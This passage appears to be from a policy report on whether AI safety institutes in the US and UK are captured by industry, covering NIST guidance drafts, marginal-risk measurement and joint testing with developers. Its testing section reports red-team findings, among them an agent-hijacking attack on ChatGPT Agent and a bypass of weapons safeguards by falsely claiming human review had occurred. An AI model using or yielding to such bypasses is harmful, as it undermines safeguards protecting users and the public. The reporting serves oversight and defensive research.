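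The administration's later steps rely even more on the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes an event on 29 September at which the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the accord. The administration hasn't said how it will check that they do.

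### Has industry advice changed an institute's guidance?

There seems to be no published evidence that an institute changed its guidance because a particular developer asked it to. The closest case is the American institute's guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, because it went through two public drafts.

The first draft came out in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it. The second draft, published in January 2025, days before the change of administration, gave more detail on testing and on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the extra harm a model makes possible compared with existing tools, and clarified how the advice applied to open-weight models.

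Developers of open models had a clear interest in those last two changes. But several academic researchers had also argued for considering marginal risk, and the idea is sensible because a chatbot adds little risk by repeating instructions that anyone can find in a library. The text changed in a direction that some companies liked, which meets part of the definition of capture, but a good argument could have produced the same change.

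The way a company calculates marginal risk could still weaken the guidance a great deal. Suppose 10 per cent of novices could complete some dangerous task with a search engine, and five companies in turn release models that each raise the success rate by five percentage points. If every company compares its model with the best tool already available, each reports a marginal risk of five points and has to do little, although the overall rate has risen from 10 to 35 per cent. If the guidance told companies to compare their models with the search engine, the fifth company would have to report 25 points.

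NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Anyone who wants evidence of industry influence could save the November draft, read the comments if NIST publishes them, and compare the final text. The passages on the comparison group and the required sample size would be the most revealing. If developers alone asked for a looser comparison and NIST adopted it without giving a reason, that would be much better evidence of capture than any count of members.

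The best-documented changes to the institutes' work so far have come from governments. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a request to help reduce "ideological bias". The members had not publicly asked for this, and some researchers among them objected. British ministers also decided to drop bias as a topic from their institute's work.

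Developers may have had more influence over the institutes' purpose than over the wording of their documents. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with a federal testing body should get relief from state AI laws. In 2026 it was also asking policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. This second request suggests that OpenAI accepts some scrutiny, since a company that wanted none would be unlikely to ask for a better-funded tester. OpenAI could also want to avoid state regulation, because a tester that can't compel anyone burdens a developer less than fifty state legislatures that can.

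### What testing with developers has found

Joint testing has found real faults, which strengthens the case for these arrangements beyond the general argument about expertise. In September 2025 OpenAI described the American centre's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. The centre's staff found two security flaws. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, these flaws could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

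OpenAI also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported that the two institutes had found ways around the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with dangerous weapons. One method was to tell the system falsely that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards as a result. The testers needed unusual access, including versions of the models with some protections removed and, in OpenAI's case, the model's normally hidden reasoning.

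These accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose, and a developer that ignored a finding would be unlikely to announce it. Still, the accounts are detailed and describe embarrassing faults in products that people were using. An institute working only from published documents would probably have missed those faults.

The British institute has also published findings unfavourable to developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, though some safeguards were improving fast. Finding a general way round the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The institute kept getting access, which counts against the strong version of the dependence argument. But the report did not name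 the models, so customers couldn't use its results to choose the safer product.

An institute has good reason to show a developer some findings before publishing them. If it has discovered how to take over a customer's computer, publishing the method before a repair would help criminals. Security researchers in this position tell the company privately and set a publication date, commonly 90 days later. The same reason doesn't apply to a finding that a model failed a safety test or that a company refused access, because nobody can use it to attack a customer. An agreement could set a publication deadline for security flaws and let the institute report failed tests and refusals of access as soon as the model is on sale. The developer could add a reply but couldn't delay the report.
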